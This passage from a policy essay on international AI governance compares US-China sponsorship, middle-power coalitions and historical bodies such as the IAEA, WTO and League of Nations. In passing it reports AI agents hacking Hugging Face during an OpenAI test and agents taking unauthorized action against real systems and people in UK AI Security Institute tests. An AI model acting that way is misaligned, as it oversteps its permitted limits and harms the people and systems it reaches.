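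Taiwan is a further difficulty. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so inspectors would need to track production there, but China claims the island as its territory. The draft suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. That might make inspections possible, but a crisis over the island could still end cooperation.

### Rules that other states did not write

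Joint sponsorship also raises a legitimacy problem. Under the draft, a Brazilian university would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train a model using more than 10²² operations. No Brazilian official would have similar power over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The Council could invite governments of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would have no vote.

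Other countries could not easily refuse to join, either. The draft denies non-members the right to run large clusters of AI chips, and members could impose sanctions on a country that tried to build superintelligence, or disrupt the project by other means. This closely fits Gruber's account of reluctant members, so even if many governments signed, that would be weak evidence that they thought the rules were fair. The training limit would probably also stop companies such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada from building larger models, although neither country would have a seat on the Council.

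Supporters argue that if superintelligence could kill everyone, the present race already endangers billions of people who never agreed to it, and the two governments would remove that danger by stopping the race. The limits would also bind the founders, who would lose the most because they have the largest AI industries. The draft also lets the Council add members and exempts many specialized uses, such as medical research.

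This answer is convincing only if the danger is as great as the authors believe and the two governments use their powers to prevent it. The governments could also use those powers to protect their own companies. Approving every large training run in the world would let American and Chinese officials see competitors' methods early and delay their work. Giving other states some of the votes would reduce this risk but slow decisions. Those states could also be allowed to appeal when inspectors refused permission, but not to veto emergency measures.

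### Agreements that depend on two presidents

Bessent has said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two leaders have met three times in 2026, and a fourth meeting is due in Miami in mid-December. Frequent meetings make quick deals possible, but a successor could quickly abandon an informal understanding.

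In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The latest understanding extends the same idea to other military operations, which suggests that interest in human control has survived a change of US president. Biden's officials also opened AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before he left office.

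A formal treaty would last longer, if two-thirds of the Senate approved it, but it would not be permanent. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning most intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987. It outlasted both of their governments and the Soviet Union, but Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2019. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular, less formal talks that begin before a crisis. Officials who meet every few months might keep communication going between summits, though a president could still order them to stop.

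### From a channel to an organization

Cooperation between the United States and China could lead to a bilateral channel, a bilateral treaty or an organization that they found and then open to others. So far they have agreed only to the channel and a bilateral dialogue.

The first signs of movement towards a treaty would be procedural. The two governments would publish a list of incidents that require a warning, set a deadline for sending it and name the offices responsible. After that, they might exchange lists of large data centres, or let each other's engineers test a method of monitoring chips. Putting export controls on the agenda would be a stronger sign, since each side would then be bargaining over something it valued. More summit declarations about human control would be very weak evidence of progress.

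Even a strong treaty between the United States and China might not lead to a central body. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia carried out the inspections themselves. Washington and Beijing could limit their AI laboratories in the same way, get most of what they wanted from each other and see no reason to share control with anyone else. A successful bilateral treaty could therefore make a central body less likely, although it might also make other countries safer.

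The United States and China would still have a reason to bring in other countries, because developers elsewhere could catch up within a few years. But they could respond by extending the rules to those countries without giving them any say. Signs that the body was truly open to others would include a clause letting any state join on published terms, a permanent staff drawn from many countries, Council seats for some of those countries, and inspection reports shared with all members. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in founding the International Atomic Energy Agency despite their rivalry, so a wider body is possible, but nothing the United States and China have published on AI so far provides for a third member.

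## The case for a coalition of middle powers

Governments that would have no say in a deal between the United States and China have begun to propose their own institutions. They do not expect either great power to found them. They would start with whichever states are willing and let the United States and China join later.

### The Støre-Stubb call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. On the day of the launch, the UN's Scientific Panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

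In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organizations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

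Third, they ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of ability at which the danger rises sharply, such as the point at which a model can help a novice make a biological weapon.

These functions range from convening, the first step of the four-step scale, to verification, the fourth. But the wording commits nobody to much. Governments can spend years exploring an institution without creating it, and "enable verification" could mean international inspectors or just methods that each government applies on its own. The leaders also don't say who would make testing mandatory, though only a government can require a company to test its models rather than rely on its promise to do so.

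Even the institution's role in convening states is open to different readings. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reproduces a summary by the Norwegian news agency NTB in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, states would meet when the technology crosses those limits. Governments would find the English version much easier to accept, because it sounds like a crisis meeting, while the Norwegian one sounds like a disciplinary hearing.

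Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and twenty countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The call remains open to others. Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch, and neither did Britain, France, India, Japan or any Latin American country.

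Recruiting some of the signatories took little effort. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that when Støre texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, he replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in". Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with President Emmanuel Macron on the French islands off Newfoundland. A few leaders who trust one another can evidently do a sponsor's first job, convening, quite easily. But the day after the launch, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

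### Canada's technology stability board

Carney has his own proposal, a global "technology stability board". His AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts on 22 September about setting up an AI safety organization, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The G7 includes the United States, so Canada does not seem to want a body that excludes Washington.

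Accounts of what the board would do vary. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) describes a board to regulate AI, while Zeff and colleagues describe a body that would help set norms and constraints. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), citing AFP, reports that in November Carney proposed methods of monitoring AI and a way to share lessons from incidents. A regulator would need authority on the third or fourth step of the scale, while a body that studies incidents and shares the lessons could manage with a secretariat.

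Canada has also been careful about claiming to lead. When reporters asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots. He did call Canada's role "very leading" in one respect, its investment of 150 million Canadian dollars in research on safer AI systems by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer. That is a large sum for research, but it does not fund an international board.

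Carney raised the subject with Xi Jinping on 17 November, during the Asian and Pacific leaders' meetings in Shenzhen. The Canadian account mentions an agreement to strengthen cooperation but no mechanism or timetable, EconoTimes reports. The next day Carney told the summit about risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. He called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026). Xi has less reason than Trump to reject the idea outright, since China says it favours international cooperation on AI. But he also has an organization in Shanghai to promote, which a Canadian board could compete with.

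The board was still a proposal in December. Solomon told reporters on 3 December that something had to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### The Canada-EU summit in Montreal

The European Union would be the most valuable partner for such a board, because it has a large market and an AI law already in force. Canada hosted the EU's leaders in Montreal on 29 and 30 October 2026, and the two sides launched an "Alliance for the Future", announced more than 20 initiatives and finished negotiating a digital trade agreement. Carney said Canada was working to become the EU's first "associate member", a status the two sides have yet to define. Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026), which lists these results, does not mention an AI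 board.

In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promised to work together on the infrastructure behind AI, including "trusted and sovereign" cloud services and computing power. They also agreed to coordinate more closely in the G7 and G20. Closer coordination may help a future board by giving officials regular contact, but the statement mostly concerns building AI capacity and reducing dependence on others, which two governments can do without a central organization.

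The statement does contain one sign that these governments accept outside authority more readily than the great powers do. They expressed "unwavering support" for the independence of the International Criminal Court and regretted American sanctions against it. Three weeks later, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia jointly warned the court not to abuse its jurisdiction. States that already accept an international court's authority, and in the EU's case common laws, may find it easier to submit to an AI body. But they have jurisdiction over fewer of the companies that such a body most needs to reach.

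### The Financial Stability Board as a model

Carney's choice of name suggests his model is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and several other financial centres. It looks for weaknesses in the world's financial system, coordinates standards and checks whether members have adopted them.

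The FSB cannot compel anyone. Its members decide by consensus, and its charter creates no legal obligations. A small secretariat in Basel supports them, so formally the FSB is on the second step of the scale. In practice it comes close to the third, because members commit to applying the agreed standards and undergoing peer review.

For example, in 2015, when Carney was chair, the FSB agreed that the world's largest banks must hold enough capital and long-term debt to absorb their losses if they failed, so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them. The banks had no legal duty to comply until national authorities adopted their own rules, as the US Federal Reserve did in 2016. The FSB also gave more time to banks from emerging economies, which in practice meant Chinese banks.

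The Financial Stability Board (FSB) appeals to supporters of a technology board because governments created it without a treaty that a senate would have to approve, and it has influenced the law in many countries. Its chair need not come from a great power. The current chair, Andrew Bailey, is the governor of the Bank of England. He reported to the G20 in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026).

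But the FSB's origins do not support starting without the great powers. The G20 created it in April 2009, with the United States and China taking part, during a crisis that had begun in American mortgage lending. It replaced a smaller forum that the G7, which also includes the United States, had set up a decade earlier. Without the Federal Reserve, an agreement on the largest banks would have missed several of the most important ones.

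The two industries also differ in the powers regulators already had. By 2009 every major economy had agencies that could license a bank, inspect its books and close it, so the FSB only had to coordinate existing powers. Schwab and colleagues found that, outside the EU, none of the middle-power jurisdictions in their study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the evaluation bodies in the sample lack the power to act on what they find. A technology board with these members would have few powers to coordinate at first.

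The comparison therefore supports Canada's design more than its timing. A light body with no treaty could suit AI, and a Canadian or a Briton could run it. The FSB's history gives no reason to think such a body would have much effect on frontier developers while their governments did not take part.

### Paris, Manchester and Barbados

On 9 November, Canada joined other governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories describe a "common responsibility" to build advanced AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available. Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere also signed, according to Nichols's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, did so less than two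 weeks before Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed robust regulation.

A company's signature cannot replace a government's, because the company can withdraw when its interests change and cannot bind its competitors. But if developers voluntarily let foreign institutes test their models, a coalition could begin some verification before the US government agreed to any.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced on 30 November that Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to his office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Unlike the Støre-Stubb call, it would start in a group that includes both frontier AI states. The G20 normally works by consensus, so either state could weaken the text, although leaders at the 2025 Johannesburg summit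 issued a declaration despite an American boycott.

Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. This order may make it easier to recruit other governments, since Britain will not be asking them to copy its own rules. It also means Britain would be asking them to accept commitments that are not yet in British law.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the tightest deadline, calling in Barbados in November for a framework on AI risk within a year. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor would have to keep pressing for it. A Secretary-General can convene governments and draw attention to problems but depends on member states for money and authority.

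The initiatives are at different stages and have different ambitions:

| Initiative | Position in December 2026 | Step it would reach if it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Støre-Stubb call | Joint appeal, open to more leaders | Third or fourth, depending on what "verification" means |
| Technology stability board | Proposal under discussion | Second, with some influence over rules |
| Paris call | Signed declaration | First |
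| Manchester Compact | Plan for 2027 | First, unless members add a secretariat |
| Barbados call | Appeal with a one-year deadline | First, or third if the framework binds its members |

None of them has yet produced a new organization. The evidence for the middle-power view consists mostly of intentions, whereas China's WAICO at least has a signed treaty.

### Why start without the great powers

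Supporters of a coalition can argue that it would have a draft agreement ready if the United States became willing to cooperate. A serious accident or a new president could bring about that change at short notice, and governments in a hurry tend to use whatever text and institutions already exist. Trump's term ends in January 2029, which leaves about two years to prepare.

Whether advance preparation is worthwhile depends on how likely the United States is to join and how much time a finished draft would save. Suppose preparation costs the coalition 10 a year for two years, or 20 in total. If the draft would bring an effective agency into operation a year sooner, and a year of the agency's work is worth 70 to the coalition after costs, then preparation is worthwhile as long as the chance of American participation is above about 29 per cent. But if the Americans insist on rewriting most of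 the text, so that the draft saves only three months, the saving is worth 17.5 and preparation is a loss even if the United States is certain to join.

The value of the draft therefore depends on whether countries that join later could accept it. If the middle powers settle every detail, the United States and China will have little to negotiate, and either government may reject the result as somebody else's rules. But a draft that leaves the hard questions open would offer little in an emergency. The middle powers could reduce this problem by agreeing first on technical matters, such as what counts as an incident and how to test a model, and leaving the voting rules until later.

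Legitimacy is another reason to start with a wider group. Under the draft treaty for joint American and Chinese sponsorship, the two governments would control which large models anyone in the world could train. The first signatories of the Støre-Stubb call come from five continents, and the leaders say that stronger oversight must not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. A body founded by such a group would be harder to dismiss as a cartel of the leading AI powers.

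Middle powers can also exclude other countries. Schwab and colleagues recount that eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention, but none was African. Five were Latin American and the rest were rich OECD members. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only after the text was complete. Kenya and South Africa signed the Støre-Stubb call from the start, but signing an appeal that others drafted is a smaller role than helping to design an institution.

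The coalition could also pool expertise. Few governments can afford a first-rate testing institute, but several already have useful parts of one. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during its tests, with nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. This is good evidence that a state with no frontier developer of its own can discover dangerous behaviour. It also shows that testing can itself cause harm, which is a reason for countries to share methods rather than each learn alone.

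Some of this cooperation has begun. Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security in October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). An international network of official institutes also works on how to measure and evaluate advanced AI. A board could give such efforts a common staff and a single place to send reports, including reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before.

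Finally, supporters see little to gain by waiting. In theory, a k-group, meaning a group of states large enough to benefit from cooperating even if others stay out, can found an organization without a dominant member. On the day of the launch, an interviewer asked Norway's digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He partly conceded the point but said that Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the research frontier.

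That is a good reason for Norway to try, but it does not show that the attempt will work. Norway wants an institution because frontier AI is concentrated in a few states, and that concentration also limits what an institution without those states can do.

### Leicht's critique

The policy researcher Anton Leicht thinks the strategy misjudges what these states can achieve. Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, which begins with the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act is the leading attempt by governments outside the United States and China to regulate the most capable models, but Leicht thinks it has faltered. The EU has repeatedly delayed putting it into effect, and enforcing it against frontier developers is politically risky.

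He adds that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. European technology rules once influenced companies abroad partly because few politicians were paying attention. Top politicians now pay attention to AI, so a rule that corporate lawyers would once have handled can become a dispute between governments.

Leicht also believes that the middle powers' position will worsen with time. Without a frontier developer, they suffer AI's disruption but collect few of the profits, and he warns that their pursuit of technological sovereignty could leave them on a "permanent periphery". He thinks they should concentrate on governing how people and companies use AI models within their borders.

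If Leicht is right about the trend, it weakens the case for waiting as well as the case for an ambitious project, because a coalition that waits for Washington to change its mind may have less to offer by then. Supporters could answer that middle powers should therefore found a body now, while they still have influence. Leicht would presumably reply that they should use that influence to secure access to models and computing power, which their economies will need whether or not a central body exists.

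His critique is most convincing against plans to restrict frontier development from outside, and less convincing against a modest board. A common system for reporting incidents would not require the United States to accept any limit on its companies, and it would help with the work that Leicht recommends, because governments need to know how models fail in use. Schwab and colleagues also accept that middle powers acting individually cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier laboratories, but they think these countries can build the practical systems around international agreements.

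### The Chatham House objection

Researchers at Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, doubt that coordination can go far under present conditions. In a 2026 paper described by Schwab and colleagues, Wilkinson and colleagues identify three obstacles: private companies hold the information about what their models can do, rivalry between states rules out binding commitments, and international institutions have no enforcement power. Wilkinson and colleagues expect meaningful global coordination to become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions.

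A coalition of middle powers would not remove any of these obstacles by itself. It could ask companies for information, but they could refuse. The last condition, however, supports the coalition's plan more than it undermines it. If coordination after a crisis depends on existing institutions, somebody has to create them beforehand, and neither Washington nor Beijing is currently building one that both could use. The UN Panel and Dialogue already exist, so supporters of a new board would have to explain why strengthening those would not be enough.

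The events of 2026 are an early test of the crisis argument. The hack of Hugging Face alarmed many governments and helped produce the Støre-Stubb call, but it did not persuade the US administration to accept international rules. Perhaps the incident was too small, but a larger one might instead make Washington take control of its own companies and share even less with foreigners. A draft agreement would help only in a crisis that made governments want to cooperate.

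Another way forward would depend less on a crisis. Schwab and colleagues cite Hodes (2026), who expects "convergence through practice". Companies would make voluntary commitments, then institutes would assess them in similar ways, and eventually customers and investors would expect compliance much as if it were the law. A middle-power board could speed this up by publishing common tests. This would produce some common rules without a central authority. Such rules may be worth having, but they are not what the Støre-Stubb signatories asked UN members to explore.

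Other critics object that appeals and boards are too slow. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against dangerous AI, welcomed the September statements but wants every country to act immediately through its own laws. He proposes licences for AI systems before development and again before release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to work on AI that improves itself. Countries would close their markets to companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. This would need no new organization, but a small country acting alone might lose access to the models.

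### Do these states agree with one another?

The middle powers agree on general aims more than on obligations. Schwab and colleagues looked at four areas of policy: assessing the gravest risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Officials would have very little shared law to build on if they tried to write common rules.

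The leaders ask more of companies than most of them require at home. They called for mandatory testing before release, yet the EU is the only jurisdiction in the study that requires developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close such gaps without waiting for an international agreement. Doing so would also make the coalition more credible, because each member would have accepted a duty before asking Washington to accept one.

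The signatories may not even agree whether AI development should slow down. Støre said the most advanced models should develop at a pace that keeps them under control. Stubb described a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing down, and preferred cooperation. Both positions can fit in an appeal, but an institution would have to decide what happens when a model crosses a threshold. If the member states had not agreed on a response, their meeting might do little more than issue another statement.

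The middle powers also have competing commitments. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the Støre-Stubb call and the founding agreement of WAICO. Australia, Singapore and the EU belong to the American-led Pax Silica, as does Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, supported mandatory testing in September, three months after his government had signed the American-backed statement in favour of light regulation.

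These positions are logically compatible. A government can support strict rules for a few frontier models while wanting light ones for everything else. Kenya may reasonably look to China for training and to Norway as an ally on safety.

So far, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan have only had to choose whether to sign. Membership would become more difficult later, because a technology board would need money and staff. If it wrote technical standards that differed from WAICO's, the three countries would also have to choose between them or try to follow both. Their willingness to pay dues, lend experts and change their own laws would be much better evidence of where they stand than their signatures.

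## Organizations that had a great-power sponsor

Great powers sponsored several organizations that people now propose as models for governing AI, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Trade Organization (WTO), the League of Nations and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB). A sponsor's four jobs are to convene governments, pay, recruit members and submit to the rules. These four cases show which of those jobs great powers have done.

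### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The first American plan for international control of atomic energy called for a far more ambitious body than today's International Atomic Energy Agency. In March 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, a government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspectors could not keep the world safe while governments ran their own nuclear programmes. It proposed an international authority that would own or operate every plant able to make material for a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to a United Nations commission in June, added that violators would face penalties no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would destroy its weapons once the authority was working effectively.

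The Soviet Union replied within days by proposing the opposite sequence, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then negotiate controls. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and under Baruch's plan he would have had to stop while the Americans kept theirs. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed reports and inspections much like those that most states accepted two decades later, except that they would also have covered the two superpowers. The United States and its allies thought them inadequate. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the commission gave up in 1949 after 200 sessions.

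The United States was probably never in a stronger position to sponsor an international atomic authority than in 1946. It alone had atomic weapons, and with Britain and Canada it was buying most of the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. The failure of its proposal, the Baruch Plan, is therefore strong evidence that a great-power sponsor is not enough when another great power refuses.

President Eisenhower tried again on 8 December 1953 with a much smaller proposal, an agency that would hold nuclear material contributed by the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful uses. He hoped the contributions would gradually shrink both superpowers' stocks of bomb material, and he stressed that governments could begin without first agreeing on a complete inspection system. By then the American monopoly had ended, and American companies feared losing reactor sales to Britain and Canada.

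The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread bomb material around the world. An American negotiator later admitted that Molotov understood the technical problem better than the US secretary of state. In May 1954 Washington told Moscow it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union, and began drafting a statute with seven countries, most of them uranium producers. In July 1955 the Soviet government agreed to join the talks and pledged 50 kilograms of uranium-235.

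Fischer connects the change with a wider thaw after Stalin's death in 1953. The American decision to go ahead probably helped too, since the Soviet Union could influence the statute only by taking part. The Soviet Union also had little to fear from the agency by then, because the drafters had dropped Baruch's penalties and serious violations would go to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

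Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the drafting group along with the Soviet Union, and a conference of 82 states approved the statute in October 1956. A member's only automatic obligation was to pay its share of the costs. Inspectors could visit only where a state had received the agency's help or had asked for inspections, either on its own or jointly with a supplier. Most of the power went to a Board of Governors on which the countries most advanced in nuclear technology had lasting seats. The conference of all members could send a budget back to the Board but could not amend it.

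Neither superpower gave the new International Atomic Energy Agency much to do. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and Britain 20, but almost none of it reached Vienna. Fischer writes in *Looking back*, an article for the agency's thirtieth anniversary, that none of Eisenhower's four main tasks for it was a near-term prospect when it opened in 1957.

The United States, the IAEA's sponsor, soon became an obstacle to the agency's growth. By the end of 1959 it had made separate nuclear agreements with 42 countries, which let Congress decide who received American material. In 1958 the United States also agreed that Euratom, the Western European nuclear organization, could inspect its own members. The IAEA's American director general, Sterling Cole, protested to President Eisenhower, and the US representative on its Board warned that "we might just as well consider the IAEA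 finished". But Eisenhower and the State Department put Western European unity first.

Canada and Japan got the inspections started. Canada supplied natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and in January 1959 the two countries persuaded the Board to apply safeguards, the agency's term for checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. India and the Soviet Union opposed the first general rules, which followed in 1961, even though these covered only small reactors and usually gave governments at least a week's notice of a visit.

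The Soviet Union changed its position abruptly in June 1963, when its delegate supported extending the rules to reactors of any size. Fischer thinks the main reason was fear of a West German bomb. Better relations with Washington after the Cuban missile crisis and regret over having helped China's weapons programme may also have contributed. The number of states with safeguards agreements rose from 11 in 1964 to 32 in 1970, and spending on safeguards more than tripled between 1965 and 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in March 1970, required its members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

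However, the sponsors exempted themselves. The treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections, although all of them have volunteered some civilian sites. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on strong inspections partly because the inspectors would mostly visit other countries. An AI agency with the same exemption could inspect data centres in Canada or South Korea but not the leading American and Chinese laboratories.

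The agency also depends on governments to act on what it finds. It can withdraw its assistance and report a violation to the Security Council, but a review by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024) notes that it cannot stop a state that breaks the rules. Its powers have tended to grow after failures. Governments strengthened safeguards, for example, after inspectors discovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when there was no crisis. This gives some support to those who want an AI institution, even a weak one, in place before a crisis.

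### From a loose trade agreement to the World Trade Organization

Governments planned an International Trade Organization during and after the Second World War, but it failed, largely because of political division within the United States, as the Levy Institute recounts. American leadership did not guarantee that the United States would accept the organization it had helped design. World trade was instead governed by the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a provisional treaty that took effect in 1948, for almost half a century before it had a proper organization.

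GATT had a small staff and met regularly, but its obligations varied between members. A "grandfather" clause let the United States keep certain older laws that the new rules would have forbidden, including one that reserved coastal shipping for American vessels (Patterson and Patterson, 2015, *Road from GATT to MTO*). Members often tolerated breaches of the rules, and from 1979 they could also choose among separate codes on subjects such as subsidies. AI governance is similarly scattered today, although governments have far fewer binding commitments to consolidate.

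Cato Institute's *Uruguay Round* notes that every GATT round began on American initiative. Ostry's *Europe 1992 and the Evolution of the Multilateral Trading System* says the United States worked for years to get governments to launch the Uruguay Round, which began in September 1986 and produced the WTO. But Canada and the European Community proposed the new organization in 1990, and the United States was reluctant to accept it until the last days of the talks in December 1993. A middle power can apparently design an international organization even when larger states have most of the leverage.

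Many developing countries resisted new obligations on patents, copyright and services, and GATT's rules protected them. Most amendments needed the support of two-thirds of the members and bound only those that accepted them. GATT's most-favoured-nation rule also generally required a country that offered a tariff cut to one member to offer it to all. India, for example, could in principle have refused the new patent rules and kept its access to the American market.

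American and European negotiators found a way around this protection:

1. They put nearly all the results of the round into one package, which each country had to accept or reject as a whole.
2. The package included a new version of GATT, legally separate from the 1947 agreement.
3. The United States and the European Community planned to join the new organization and then withdraw from the old agreement.
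4. Their withdrawal would end their duty under the old agreement to give its remaining members most-favoured-nation treatment.

A country that refused the package could have stayed in the 1947 agreement, but it would have lost its treaty rights in the two largest markets. Raghavan (1990), in *U.S., EEC Pressure Tactics to Force Third World Conform*, reported the threat from Geneva in October 1990, more than three years before the round ended. His tone is hostile, but later events confirmed his report. The WTO opened in January 1995, the United States and the European Community left the old agreement, and almost all of that agreement's other members joined the WTO within about two years.

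Formally, governments had agreed by consensus. Steinberg (2003), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power*, calls this way of making decisions "organized hypocrisy". He argues that the legal equality of states mattered when governments launched trade rounds, but that they closed the rounds, and settled the binding rules, through bargaining based on power. The resulting deals could favour strong states and might even leave some countries worse off. The WTO's founding is probably the clearest case of the reluctant membership that Gruber describes.

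A negotiator's memoir in The Wilson Quarterly (2015) offers a more generous explanation, that the talks covered so much that each of the 116 participating countries had a stake in their success. Developing countries did gain something, including a promise to phase out quotas on their textiles. Both accounts can be true, since the package's breadth gave countries reasons to want it, and the planned withdrawal gave those that still preferred the old agreement a reason to sign.

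The WTO received much more authority than the IAEA had at its founding. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. In the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and the winner can get permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply. That puts the WTO on the third step of centralization and partway up the fourth. The United States had wanted stronger enforcement, and it submitted to rulings against itself for years. It later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear an appeal. A sponsor can evidently stop submitting to an organization's authority long after the organization is established.

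Governments combined scattered trade rules in one organization, the WTO, which is an encouraging precedent for doing the same with AI rules. But the method depended on countries already having trade rights they needed to keep, which sponsors could threaten by leaving the old agreement. No AI agreement gives its members comparable rights, so nobody could threaten them by leaving it. The plan also needed two sponsors to act together. If the European Community had stayed in the old agreement, a reluctant country could have refused the package and kept its rights in Europe.

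China joined the WTO late, in 2001, after 15 years of negotiation, and had to accept rules that others had written. A major power can therefore join an international body after its founding if membership is valuable enough.

### The League of Nations

Woodrow Wilson called for an association of nations in January 1918, in the last of his Fourteen Points for ending the First World War. In 1919, he chaired the commission in Paris that wrote the covenant of the League of Nations. British and French officials had their own plans, but Wilson insisted on putting the covenant in the peace treaty so that governments could not easily accept one without the other.

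The most important resistance came from the US Senate. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of its foreign relations committee, objected especially to Article 10 of the Treaty of Versailles, under which League of Nations members promised to defend one another's territory against aggression. He offered to approve the treaty with reservations, including one protecting Congress's right to decide on war. Wilson told Democrats to reject this offer. In March 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

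The League had already opened that January, and Britain and France became its leading powers. Members shared the costs on the Universal Postal Union's scale, a model WAICO has now adopted. The League set up a permanent secretariat in Geneva, and in 1921 it settled a dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands. An organization can therefore start work without the state that proposed it, at least if other great powers remain.

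The United States stayed involved where it saw an advantage. It joined the International Labour Organization, the League's sister body for labour standards, in 1934, and the Rockefeller Foundation, a private American charity, helped pay for the League's health work. But neither brought the United States under the covenant's obligations on war and peace.

The United States' absence from the League of Nations mattered most when the League tried to restrain a powerful state. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members restricted trade with Italy but left out oil, partly because American companies, which were outside the League's reach, could have supplied it. A ban on AI chips would face the same difficulty if a major producer stayed outside it.

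But American membership might not have saved Ethiopia. Britain and France wanted Italy as an ally against Germany and were unwilling to close the Suez Canal to its troopships. The League's Council also normally needed unanimity. The League's failure shows that a holdout can weaken sanctions, but it is poor evidence that America's absence was the main cause.

Wilson did as much as anyone to found the League, but he could not make the United States a member. A proposal from an American president, or from the heads of American AI companies, is therefore weaker evidence of sponsorship than it looks. Other governments would be wise to find out early which commitments Congress would approve, and to design a body that could still work if Congress refused.

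### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Jakarta in October 2013, and a year later 21 Asian governments, including China's, signed a memorandum to create it. China offered to supply the largest share of the money and to host the headquarters in Beijing. Asia needed far more roads, ports and power lines than existing lenders could finance. China also had a grievance, because the US Congress was holding up a reform that would have given China more votes in the IMF.

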